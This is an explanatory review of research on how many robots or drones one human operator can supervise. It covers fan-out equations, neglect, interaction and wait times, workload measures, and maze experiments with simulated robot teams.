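# How operator performance changes as one person controls more robots or drones

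## What it means for one operator to control several robots, and how performance is measured

One person can control several robots or drones at once if the machines do part of the work themselves. The operator gives each vehicle a goal, checks on its progress and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have tested it with simulated and real vehicles, mostly between 2002 and 2012. The number of vehicles assigned to one operator at one time is called the team size. The team's total output generally rises with the first few extra vehicles, then levels off or falls, while delays, errors and the strain on the operator grow.

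### From steering to supervising

A rescue operator might use six wheeled robots to explore a damaged building after an earthquake. One screen shows a map that fills in as the robots explore, with six small camera views beside it. Robot 3 has stopped at the end of a corridor because it has no new goal. Robot 5's camera shows something that could be an arm or a length of pipe, and a person has to decide which. The other four are driving along planned routes and need no attention for now. The operator drags a new goal for robot 3 onto the map and opens robot 5's camera view. While the operator is doing this, robot 1 gets stuck against a table leg.

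Under manual control, the operator steers one robot with a joystick, watching a single camera picture and correcting the robot's course from second to second. If the operator looks away, the robot stops or hits something. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe the person and machine in manual control as a single coupled loop, which engineers cannot analyse separately. Under supervisory control, a computer closes that loop by reading the sensors and driving the motors, while the person sets the starting conditions, monitors the robot and adjusts from time to time. Sheridan and Hennessy note that this removes much of the manual work but depends on the operator's decisions, which can be wrong.

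The information exchanged between person and machine also changes. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* describes a supervisor who sends goals, constraints, plans and suggestions, and receives reports of progress and difficulties, with raw sensor data on request. Early interest in this kind of control came partly from space, where signal delay made steering a distant machine by hand slow and awkward. A vehicle that can keep working through a delay can also keep working while its operator attends to another vehicle, and Sheridan notes that one command station can supervise many such machines.

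How closely an operator must control a vehicle depends on which parts of the job the vehicle handles itself. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) uses a model with three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the middle one navigates between waypoints, and the outermost manages the mission and the payload, such as a camera. The innermost loop takes the most attention, so an operator with several aircraft has to leave flying and routine navigation to the automation. The rescue operator above was working in the outermost loop until robot 1 got stuck. The operator may then have to drive it free by hand, leaving the other five robots unwatched.

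Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, simulated this kind of work in a laboratory. Participants used a team of simulated robots to get objects out of a maze in eight minutes, after which the maze "blew up" with everything left in it. The left-hand screen showed the map, the robots and the objects found so far. To direct a robot, the participant clicked its button and dragged its goal icon to a spot on the map. The software drew a route, which the participant could change. Participants could direct only one robot at a time. When a robot reached an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States on the right-hand screen, a task that stood in for identifying the object from a camera picture. Icons beside each robot's button warned that the robot had reached its goal, was waiting at an object, was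 carrying an object without orders to leave, or was still in the maze with less than a minute left.

### Why organisations want more vehicles per operator

Many robots have needed more than one person each. *Teams*, part of an online review of human–robot interaction, reports that a military drone typically has a pilot and a second person for the cameras and sensors, while a search-and-rescue robot typically has two or more people. Having one person control several robots could lower costs and extend each person's reach. Porat and colleagues add that fewer operators means less training.

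Armed forces have for years had the stated aim of putting one person in control of several vehicles. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a NATO task group's report, Draper and van Breda (2012) envisioned a single supervisor for several autonomous vehicles and identified situation awareness, workload, performance and safety as being at risk. Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators* describes a current shortage of operators, with the army turning its attention to training as small attack drones reach more squads. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system already in use at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, the software plans routes for the whole group, and the drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with one click and flies by hand only in the last minutes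 of the mission. The ministry says one battalion's cargo deliveries doubled within a month, but it does not give the number of drones per operator or say whether the battalion also received more drones that month. The doubling is therefore evidence that the system is useful in the field, but it does not measure the effect of the number of drones per operator.

Rescue services are short of time as well as people, and several robots can search different parts of a building at once. Commercial drone work is also moving toward using several machines at once. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects a proposed US rule on routine flights beyond the pilot's view to change emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. But whether one person can control several rescue robots is disputed. *Teams* cites field trials in support of the view that one robot needs at least two operators,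 because the task is demanding and the operators themselves need protection.

Large-scale drone delivery is impractical with one pilot per aircraft. Walsh (2026), in *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*, reports that the company wants to make these flights around Phoenix and Tucson. If, for illustration, each flight lasted 20 minutes and the flights were spread evenly over 12 hours, about 3,600 drones would be in the air at any moment. The company would need 3,600 pilots on shift if each handled one drone, or 360 if each handled ten. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a profile in MIT Technology Review, describes a pilot at the delivery firm Flytrex who already watches up to ten drones at busy times. He does not fly them but is trained to take over, and he once brought a drone back when the wind rose seconds after take-off.

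Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of similar vehicles that one operator can control effectively. Its value depends on how they define and measure effectiveness.

### The measures

Total performance is what the whole team achieves in a mission, such as victims found, targets handled or parcels delivered. Performance per robot is that total divided by the team size. Errors include overlooking victims, misidentifying objects and sending vehicles to the wrong place. Experimenters usually count lost vehicles separately, though some include them in a single score. Crandall and Cummings told their participants to maximise the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze at the end. A team that collected 12 objects and lost two robots would score the same as one that collected ten and lost none. Whether those results are equally good depends on the price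 of a robot, so it helps to look at both counts.

Response time is the delay between an event and the operator's reaction to it. It needs careful definition because delays can differ greatly between events in the same session. In the first study by Porat and colleagues, five experienced military operators each checked the health of five simulated aircraft by comparing on-screen readings with a paper checklist. They took an average of three minutes to notice that an aircraft had left its route and 13 minutes to find the source of a fault.

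Workload is the demand that a task places on the operator. The usual instrument is the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and colleagues developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. The manual from NASA sets out two steps. After a task, the operator rates six sources of load from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure (the manual's term is temporal demand), own performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so that a bad result raises the score. The operator also sees the six sources in all 15 possible pairs and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the operator picks a source, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Here is an example with invented ratings:

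| Source of load | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Performance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 310 | 15 | 1,000 |

The weighted score is 1,000 / 15, or about 67. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings, which here gives 310 / 6, or about 52. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared this "Raw TLX" with the original, with conflicting results about which version was more sensitive. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, found a similar gap between the two scores when seven people completed the full procedure after reading a chart. The same ratings averaged 65 with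 weights and 52 without. The sample was tiny, but it suggests that the difference between a score of 65 in one robot study and 52 in another may come entirely from the scoring method rather than from workload.

Hart gives other reasons to interpret workload scores carefully. There is no agreed score above which workload is too high, so researchers cannot set a maximum team size from the questionnaire alone. People's ratings also shift with whatever they did just before, which matters when the same person works with four robots and then with twelve. An operator may maintain performance with more robots by working much harder, so that the workload score rises while the number of finds stays the same. Dull monitoring can also produce high ratings, even though the operator appears to have little to do.

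Situation awareness is knowing what the vehicles are doing, what it means and what will happen next. Crandall and Cummings distinguish awareness of one robot from awareness of the whole team, and an operator can have either without the other. While the rescue operator studies the shape in robot 5's camera, they know robot 5's situation very well but are losing track of the team. One common way to measure awareness is to freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask the operator questions, but this interrupts the activity under study. In 2007, Crandall and Cummings considered how to measure awareness objectively without such intrusion an open problem. Workload scores can't substitute for a measure of awareness, because Hart found that the two rose together in some studies, moved in opposite directions in others and had no link in the rest.

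### Total performance and performance per robot

Much confusion about the "best" number of robots comes from mixing up total performance and performance per robot. The figures in this table are invented:

| Team size | Total finds | Finds per robot | Change in total for each added robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 2 | – |
| 8 | 12 | 1.5 | +1 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.83 | −0.5 |

When the team grows from four robots to eight, it finds more victims in total but fewer per robot. Performance per robot falls whenever an added robot contributes less than the current average. Here, the first four robots averaged two finds each, and each added robot contributed one. Total performance falls only when an added robot's net contribution is negative, for instance because it draws the operator away from robots that were doing well.

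Performance can therefore start to degrade at different team sizes on different measures. In the table, performance per robot has already dropped at eight robots, while the total drops only at twelve. Workload might have risen from the first extra robot, and response times might have stayed flat until the operator could no longer keep up. Which measure matters most depends on what is scarce. A rescue service with plenty of cheap robots and one trained operator would pick eight robots, since eight find the most people. A service that had to buy expensive robots, but could find a second operator, might do better with two teams of four, which would find 16 people in total if the teams did not get in each other's way.

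A team's total can also level off because of the task rather than the operator. Crandall and Cummings made 22 objects available in each session, so no team could collect more than 22, however well its operator managed.

### What else changes when a vehicle joins the team

If each robot needs the operator's help once every two minutes, four robots produce two requests for help a minute and twelve produce six. The operator of twelve robots also has to scan twelve camera views instead of four, and has more robots to choose between each time one needs help. If that operator finds fewer victims, the cause could be the more frequent requests, the crowded display, the extra choices or some mixture. A plot of performance against team size shows the combined effect of all three.

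Changing the display alone can greatly reduce the time an operator needs to check each aircraft. Porat and colleagues kept the team at five aircraft but showed all the health readings together and marked each one as normal, warning or fault. The time to check one aircraft fell from five minutes to two. In a later condition they raised the number of aircraft from ten towards twenty, but they also sorted the readings into four groups and removed the position data. Comparing that condition with the earlier ones would therefore mix the effect of more aircraft with the effect of a simpler screen.

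Three variables tend to change together, and experiments have to separate them: the number of vehicles, the event rate, and the level of autonomy. The event rate is the number of events per unit of time that need the operator, and it matters whether these are counted per vehicle or for the whole mission. Twelve robots that each call the operator every two minutes produce six calls a minute, as do four robots that each call every 40 seconds, so comparing these two teams changes the number of robots but not the total demand. The level of autonomy is how much of the work a vehicle or its planning software does without the operator. It affects both how often a vehicle needs help and whether the operator's effort grows with the number of vehicles. In the Ukrainian system, marking an area on the map takes one action whether there are three drones or thirty, but flying the last few minutes by hand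 has to be done separately for each drone.

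## How interaction time and neglect time limit the number of robots

An operator can attend to a second robot only while the first works without help. The maximum team size therefore depends on how long each robot can work alone and how long the operator must then spend on it. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, expressed this limit as an equation in the early 2000s.

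### The basic equation

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defines neglect time and interaction time for a single robot. The robot works well just after the operator gives it a command. Without further attention, its effectiveness tends to fall because it reaches its goal and stops, drifts off course or meets an obstacle. Neglect time is how long its effectiveness stays above the lowest level the designer accepts. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again.

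Suppose that an operator can leave each robot alone for 60 seconds and needs 15 seconds to serve it. The operator serves robot A and leaves it. The next 60 seconds have room for four interactions of 15 seconds, with robots B, C, D and E. The operator gets back to A just as its neglect time runs out, and the round begins again. That makes five robots:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60 / 15 + 1 = 5

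The ratio is the number of other robots the operator can attend to during one robot's neglect time, and the 1 is the neglected robot itself. With a sixth robot, attending to each robot once would take 90 seconds, and every robot would spend 15 of those seconds below the acceptable level of performance.

Doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds or halving the interaction time to 7.5 seconds raises the fan-out from 5 to 9. Doubling both times leaves it at 5. A robot with almost no neglect time, such as one steered by joystick, has a fan-out of about 1 however quick its controls are. Olsen and Goodrich also express the limit through "robot attention demand", the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up. With the original times, it is 15 / (15 + 60), or 20 percent, so five robots use up all of the operator's time.

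Changing interaction time often affects neglect time, and vice versa. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and can then reason for itself for a long time, but writing the instructions might take so long that the operator has less free time than before. Some changes raise fan-out without helping the mission. A slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so the operator can neglect it for longer, but it also takes longer to reach the target. An operator can cut the interaction time per robot by sending one command to several robots at once, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out.

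Researchers still use this arithmetic for rough planning. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) describes a robot that collects its own training data with occasional human help. On a test-tube task, a person helped for 42 seconds out of every 1,365 that the robot ran. At that rate, ten robots would take up about 31 percent of one person's time, and one person could handle at most about 32. According to the paper, these averages don't set an upper limit on how many robots call for help at once or how long each one waits.

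The number of robots one person can control also depends on the level of performance the designer will accept. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) measured how quickly a robot's performance falls while the operator neglects it in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes, and the software regularly made them switch to arithmetic or to guiding a second robot. After 30 seconds alone, a robot following a list of waypoints was still at about 40 percent of its capacity, while robots that were under joystick control or had instructions only for the next junction were at or near zero. A designer who accepts 40 percent could therefore let the operator leave the waypoint robot for 30 seconds. One who wants 60 percent would have to bring the operator back sooner and accept a smaller team.

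Fan-out is thus the largest team that an operator can keep above a minimum level of performance, but total performance may be higher with fewer robots. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010) simulated an operator who could manage at most ten robots. Total performance peaked when the operator used half of that capacity, because the operator then had time to return to each robot before its performance fell to the minimum. The simulation assumed that performance rises and falls linearly, so the figure of one half may not apply to real teams.

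### Activity time instead of neglect time

Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first tried to do it without a user. They put a simulated robot at a random place, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or stopped making progress. These times were consistently too long to fit the equation. Videos of users showed that they often intervened early, redirecting a robot that was heading for a dead end before it got there. They also didn't trust the robots to get around small obstacles, so they set nearer goals than the robots could have handled. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how much a robot was already moving while its user attended to it.

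They replaced neglect time with activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. This takes in the users' habits as well as the robot's abilities. The equation becomes:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

The two times are linked by overlap, the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also active:

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

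Olsen and Wood illustrate this with a car and a factory robot. A car moves almost all the time that its driver is steering, so its overlap is close to 1. Its neglect time is tiny, so its activity time and interaction time are nearly equal, and a person can drive only one car at a time. A factory robot does nothing while an engineer sets it up, so its overlap is 0. But after a day of setup it may run for months, so its fan-out is very high.

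In the example with a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds, full overlap gives an activity time of 75 seconds and a fan-out of 5, as before. With no overlap, the activity time is 60 seconds and the fan-out is 4. The operator still looks after five robots, but one is always standing still while the operator serves it. The 2004 equation counts the average number of active robots, so its result can be up to one lower than the 2003 equation's for the same team.

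*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) again separates the robot's abilities from the user's habits, distinguishing the time a robot can work by itself from the time its user thinks it can. If the robot in the example could run for 60 seconds but its operator always came back after 30, the operator would have time for three robots instead of five. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulated escape room built to measure both times, in which players send robots to fetch keys and estimate how long each one will work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* reports that both older equations overestimated the number of robots people kept going. A more capable robot may therefore add little to fan-out until its operator learns to leave it alone for longer.

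### The parts of interaction time

The equations treat interaction time as a single number, but Olsen and Wood divide it into at least four parts.

During monitoring and selection, the operator looks over the robots and decides which one to help next. Software can offer each robot in turn, which takes no effort from the operator but may leave an urgent case waiting. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a guard who misses a fast intruder because the screen cycles through the security cameras. Software can also rank the robots by need, but if it ranks them by lack of progress, it will keep offering a robot with a broken wheel even when the operator should abandon it.

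Context switching requires the operator to work out where the chosen robot is, what it was doing and what has gone wrong. A forward camera doesn't show what is beside or behind the robot, so the operator must remember this or look again. Switching between different kinds of robot takes longer, since the operator also has to recall what each kind can do. Olsen and Goodrich think context switching probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. Automatic selection won't remove this step, and may lengthen it if the operator doesn't know why the software picked that robot.

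During *problem solving*, the operator plans what the robot should do. How long this takes depends on how difficult the task is and how much the operator understands and trusts the robot. The number of other robots has very little effect.

*Command expression* is the step in which the operator enters the command. Olsen and Wood found that it was a minor part of total interaction time when people controlled several robots.

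Monitoring should take longer when there are more robots to check, and context switching should take longer when their situations vary more. An interaction time measured with one robot will then be too low for a team. For example, if each interaction takes 5 seconds for planning and commands, plus 2 seconds for every robot in the team, the interaction time with one robot is 7 seconds. With a neglect time of 60 seconds, the basic equation gives 60 / 7 + 1, or about 9 robots. But with nine robots, each interaction takes 23 seconds, so serving the other eight takes 184 seconds, about three times the neglect time. The limit is five robots, because each interaction then takes 15 seconds and serving the other four takes 60 seconds, which equals the neglect time.

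Robots that can work unattended for longer also raise the limit by less than they would under the basic equation. Doubling the neglect time in this illustration to 120 seconds raises the limit from five robots to seven, but it would rise to nine if interaction time stayed fixed at 15 seconds. Fan-out therefore depends on the robot, the interface, the task and the size of the team.

### Olsen and Wood's experiments

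Olsen and Wood tested their equation with simulated robots in randomly generated mazes. A user moved each robot by dragging a small square that marked its goal. The task was to touch every target as quickly as possible. The screen hid each part of the maze until a robot had visited it. The three types of robot had the same controls. "Simple" robots headed straight for the goal and stopped at the first obstacle. "Bounce" robots bounced off obstacles but got trapped in dead ends. "Plan" robots detected obstacles within a certain distance and planned a path around them.

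At first, paid students worked alone, and some made so little effort that their results were useless. The researchers then held races in which eight people competed for cash prizes. In the first competition, each person ran eight races with 18 robots, ten targets and obstacles covering 35 percent of the maze. In the second, obstacles covered 22 percent of the maze. The third used the original mazes on a low-resolution display, so users had to scroll.

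Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving people more robots than they could use and counting how many were active on average. They could not observe interaction time directly, because people spend much of it thinking. Instead, they divided activity time by fan-out and called the result "interaction effort". If the equation is right, interaction effort should depend on the interface and stay the same for all three types of robot.

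| Robot type | First race: fan-out / effort | Fewer obstacles: fan-out / effort | Scrolling: fan-out / effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 / 3.06 | 1.84 / 2.88 | 1.12 / 4.48 |
| Bounce | 2.94 / 2.77 | 3.36 / 3.38 | 2.47 / 3.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 / 2.88 | 9.09 / 2.69 | 3.97 / 3.63 |

In the first two competitions, fan-out rose steeply with the robots' abilities, while interaction effort did not differ significantly between the robot types. Removing obstacles lengthened the plan robots' activity time from 14.4 to 24.2 and raised their fan-out from about five to nine. Scrolling made the interface worse and, as expected, raised interaction effort for every type. The increase was 46 percent for the simple robots but only about 25 percent for the others, a difference the equation does not predict. Olsen and Wood explain that users of the simple robots were almost fully occupied with one robot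 and spent their time entering commands, whereas users of the other types spent more of their time planning.

These results support the equation less strongly than they may appear to. Suppose a user gives 200 commands in 600 seconds, and each command keeps a robot active for 15 seconds. The active time adds up to 3,000 seconds, so five robots are active on average. Interaction effort is 15 / 5 = 3 seconds, which is also the average time between commands. A constant interaction effort therefore means that people gave commands at the same pace whichever robots they controlled. It can't confirm how long the interactions took, because the calculation counts a user's idle time as interaction.

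A fourth competition varied the robots' speed, since a faster robot reaches an obstacle sooner. At the highest of three speeds, the simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, meaning that users could not keep even one robot moving all the time. Interaction effort was 3.67 at that speed, up from about 3.1 at the lower speeds. For the bounce robots, a fivefold increase in speed cut fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62, and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood interpret this drop in effort as evidence of the effort of monitoring robots and switching between them, which shrinks when a person has fewer active robots.

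The evidence for these added demands is mixed, though. In the first two competitions, the plan robots had by far the highest fan-out but needed no more effort than the others. Smarter robots may have saved their users enough planning to offset the extra monitoring. The experiments also always had 18 robots in the maze, and only the number that people could keep active varied. They therefore do not show how interaction time changes when the team grows from, say, four robots to 18.

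### When the task has no use for more robots

A more direct way to find the limit is to add robots until total performance stops rising, a level Olsen and Wood call the fan-out plateau. They sketched the plateau they expected but did not measure it, because that would have taken many runs at every team size, and a realistic task can last from 20 minutes to several hours. Counting active robots takes much less time, but the surplus robots add to the operator's workload.

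Performance can also plateau while the operator still has time to spare. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation. The task may be too small for more robots to help, or the space may be too crowded for them to work in. If there are two targets, for example, a third robot has nothing to do. Crowding occurred in Olsen and Wood's early tests, when all the robots started in one corner of the maze. Only a few robots fit at the edge of the explored area, and users concentrated on these lead robots instead of bringing others forward. Spreading the robots around the outside of the maze solved this. In versions where users could see the whole maze from the start, saturation came much sooner, because reaching known targets is a smaller task than searching for them.

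An experimenter can tell the two kinds of plateau apart by adding a second operator while keeping the robots and task the same. If the robots then achieve much more, the first operator was the bottleneck, but if the total barely changes, the task is probably the limit. Whetten and colleagues made this comparison with six bomb-detecting robots and eight mine-sweeping robots. In 20 minutes, people working alone found an average of 28 mines, and pairs found about 30 between them. Most of the mines lay near building entrances and the rest were scattered and hard to find, so the search yielded less as it went on.

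The participants also had to answer questions from a simulated commander. Members of pairs each answered 42 percent more than people working alone, so they evidently had spare time that they could not use in the mine search. A simpler version with only the bomb-detecting robots gave a less clear result. In a site with five buildings, single operators found about five bombs and pairs found about seven, rather than twice as many. Whetten and colleagues attribute the shortfall to task saturation, but the difference per person was not statistically significant, and the effort of coordinating two people could also have contributed.

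The experimenter can also keep the operator and robots the same but enlarge the task, for instance by adding targets in separate areas. If more robots then become active and the total rises, the task caused the earlier plateau. Idle robots suggest an overloaded operator only if there was useful work for them to do.

### Teams of different robots

The basic equation applies to identical robots. Crandall and colleagues class a mixed team as feasible only if every robot's neglect time is at least as long as the combined interaction times of all the other robots. For identical robots, this condition gives the same limit as the basic equation.

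A hypothetical team has one scout, with a neglect time of 20 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, and two carriers, each with a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds. The carriers pass the test easily, but the team fails because serving both carriers takes 30 seconds, which is longer than the scout's neglect time. An operator could still manage the team by returning to the scout after each carrier, which would leave the scout unattended for only 15 seconds at a time.

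This team would meet an earlier rule from Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*. The rule requires only that the robots' attention demands total no more than 100 percent, and here they total about 56 percent. But it can be too lenient because it ignores the order in which the robots need help. If each carrier needed 30 seconds of uninterrupted attention, the total would still be only about 73 percent, but the scout would drop below its acceptable level every time. In simulations, Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, found that the largest manageable team was never smaller than the basic fan-out figure, and could be larger when robots differed or task lengths varied. These simulations show how many robots can be scheduled, whereas the lower figures from Perkins and colleagues come from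 what people did.

Both Crandall rules also assume that the robots work independently. To test predictions based on this assumption, Crandall and colleagues had 24 people each guide three robots to nine goals in a maze. The predicted completion times were close to the actual times in simple mazes. In complex mazes with robots that needed frequent instructions, people finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so people stationed the robots in different areas, waited for a goal to appear near one of them and ignored the rest.

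## What happens when robots have to wait for the operator

The basic equation assumes that the operator returns to each robot just as its neglect time runs out. In practice, two robots may need help at the same moment, or one may get stuck while the operator is studying another's camera picture. A waiting robot contributes little or nothing to the mission. In the mid-2000s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured this wait time in two experiments, one with simulated ground robots and one with simulated aircraft, and tried to add it to the fan-out formula.

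### Three kinds of waiting

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) divide waiting into three types by cause. All three can affect the rescue operator with six robots.

A robot that needs a new goal waits during the interaction itself, standing still while the operator looks at the map, chooses a goal and enters it. This wait tends to be short when the operator steers by hand, because each correction takes only a moment. Planning a new mission for an aircraft can take much longer.

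Robot 3 is waiting in a queue if it has stopped and the operator knows this but is still examining a shape in robot 5's camera. If three robots stop at once and each needs 15 seconds of attention, the second waits 15 seconds and the third waits 30.

A robot stuck against a table leg may wait seconds or minutes for help, depending on when the operator next looks at it. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, point out that a slow decline is harder to notice than a sudden breakdown. For example, a robot with a slightly miscalibrated gyroscope keeps moving but drifts further and further off course. Operators can miss such problems when they are overloaded or bored.

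Faster controls shorten the first two kinds of waiting, because each second saved on one robot also lets the operator get to the next one a second sooner. They do little when the operator hasn't noticed that a robot needs help. Shortening that wait takes an alarm or a better overview of the team.

How much a wait matters depends on the mission. Mitchell and colleagues note that an aircraft due to reach its target 30 seconds early can wait that long without harm, but a slightly longer delay may lose the target. A robot clearing mines can often wait for minutes without harm.

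### The revised formula

Cummings and Mitchell add wait time to the basic equation:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

Wait time here includes only the time a robot spends in a queue for the operator or waiting for the operator to notice that it needs help, because interaction time already includes any waiting during an interaction. With the earlier neglect time of 60 seconds and interaction time of 15 seconds, an average wait of 15 seconds reduces the number of robots one operator can control from five to three (60 / (15 + 15) + 1).

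Cummings and Mitchell reason that waiting effectively lengthens the interaction. They intended the result as a more cautious upper limit than the original, not an exact prediction. But waiting takes up the robot's time, not the operator's. While robot 3 waits, the operator is working on robot 5, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Wait time also depends on team size. The average wait would be shorter with four robots than with eight, so an average measured with eight is a poor basis for deciding whether four is too many.

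### Two to eight robots in a maze

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, measured all these times in their maze experiment. The operator had to choose each robot's goals and find a city on a map for each object. Twelve people, ten of them students, each completed six eight-minute sessions. They worked with two, four, six and eight robots in varying order, then repeated the first two team sizes they had used. There were 18 sessions for each team size except six robots, which had 17 because of technical problems.

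Teams of two robots collected just under eight objects per session on average. The average rose with four robots and again with six, then levelled off. Teams of six and eight collected about three more objects than teams of two, so quadrupling the number of robots raised the total by roughly 40 percent. Even the largest teams collected only about half of the 22 available objects, so a shortage of objects didn't cause the levelling off.

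The task still explains part of the levelling off. In their journal article on the same experiment, Crandall and Cummings report that both small and large teams collected the objects near the exits, but the larger teams also collected more from deep inside the maze. Those trips took longer, so the number of objects collected understates how much more work the larger teams did.

Participants lost more robots as team size grew, and losses jumped clearly between four robots and six. Some participants misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long it would take to find a city, and some used too many robots towards the end. After subtracting a point for each lost robot, scores peaked somewhere between four and six robots. Crandall and Cummings did not test teams of five, so the exact peak is unknown. If each lost robot cancelled out five objects instead of one, the best team size would probably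 be smaller.

### Where the time went

Crandall and Cummings used clicks on the robot buttons and other mouse activity to time interactions. Neglect time ran from the end of an interaction until the robot reached its goal or the operator returned to it. If the robot reached its goal first, its time there without attention counted as waiting. The table gives their averages in seconds, followed by three columns calculated from those averages.

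| Team size | Interaction | Neglect | Waiting | Share of cycle spent waiting (calculated) | Average number of robots working unattended (calculated) | Share of operator's time spent on interactions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.19 | 22.26 | 8.71 | 18% | 0.9 | 74% |
| 4 | 16.86 | 36.63 | 26.88 | 33% | 1.8 | 84% |
| 6 | 15.82 | 44.67 | 45.03 | 43% | 2.5 | 90% |
| 8 | 15.74 | 52.22 | 67.58 | 50% | 3.1 | 93% |

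With two robots, for example, each robot's full cycle lasts 49.16 seconds. The operator spends 18.19 seconds on the robot, the robot works unattended for 22.26 seconds (45 percent of the cycle), and it waits for 8.71 seconds (18 percent). On average, 0.9 robots are therefore working unattended at any moment, and the operator is busy with one of the two robots 74 percent of the time.

Going from four robots to eight therefore meant that, on average, about 1.3 more robots were working and 2.7 more were waiting. With eight robots, the operator had almost no spare time.

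The same averages help explain why the number of objects stopped rising. The average time from the start of one interaction to the start of the next is the cycle length divided by the team size, which is about 25 seconds with two robots, 20 with four, 18 with six and 17 with eight. If these averages held throughout an eight-minute session, the operator would complete about 20, 24, 27 and 28 interactions. Each object required at least two interactions, one to send a robot to it and one to identify it when the robot arrived. Going from six robots to eight added only about one interaction per session, which isn't enough to collect another object.

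The length of each interaction may also have contributed to the losses. Interactions averaged about 16 seconds, so an operator could serve just under four robots in the last minute. Ordering a robot to leave the maze probably took less time than that, since it didn't require a search for a city, but an operator with six or eight robots still inside had little time to spare.

Interaction time fell by about two seconds in larger teams, despite the extra monitoring and context switching. Operators took about 1.7 seconds to choose the next robot whatever the team size, probably because warning icons marked the robots that needed help. But when Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate which robot the operator should have served at each point, they found that operators picked that robot less often as the team grew.

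Neglect time more than doubled as teams grew, even though the robots were identical. People with two robots had time to micromanage them and often changed a robot's route or goal before it arrived. With larger teams, they left the robots alone and thought more about the overall plan. They also sent robots deeper into the maze, which took longer. The neglect time measured with two robots therefore reflects people's habits more than the robots' abilities.

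### Why both formulas miss the limit

An engineer would like to test a system with one team size and predict the best size from the results. The next table shows what each formula predicts from each team's averages.

| Team size observed | Basic formula (calculated) | Revised formula (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.22 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 3.17 | 1.84 |
| 6 | 3.82 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 4.32 | 1.63 |

Crandall and Cummings report a basic result of 2.45 for two robots, but their averages give 22.26 / 18.19 + 1 = 2.22. In their journal article, they also say the basic result for six robots falls within the observed range of four to six, but their averages give 3.82, slightly below that range.

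The result of the basic formula depends heavily on how many robots were in the team used for the measurements. An engineer who tested only two robots would conclude that the limit was about two, because participants with two robots kept interrupting the robots. Only the measurements from eight robots give a figure within the observed range.

The revised formula gives more consistent results, because wait time and neglect time grew together, but they are far too low. It puts the limit below two robots at every team size, yet participants did best with four to six. The formula equals 1 divided by the share of the cycle that a robot spends waiting or with the operator, and that share was more than half at every team size. With eight robots it was about 61 percent, and 1 / 0.61 is about 1.6. Cummings and Mitchell meant the formula to give an upper limit, but it doesn't do so in this experiment.

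Crandall and Cummings tried two other methods in the journal article. Counting the active robots, as Olsen and Wood had done, gave an estimate of about four robots from the eight-robot sessions. The estimates from the smaller teams were lower because those teams had too few surplus robots for the method to work. The 2005 method from Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues also accounts for how well robots perform with and without the operator's attention. It predicted a best team size of three based on the sessions with two, four or eight robots, and five based on those with six.

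The researchers had more success when they simulated whole missions. They used data from sessions with one team size to model how the robots performed, how long operators took to choose a robot and which robot they tended to choose. They then averaged 10,000 simulated missions for each prediction. The predictions followed the actual trends in objects collected and robots lost but were slightly pessimistic. Predictions for large teams based on two-robot sessions were the least accurate, since people manage two robots differently from eight.

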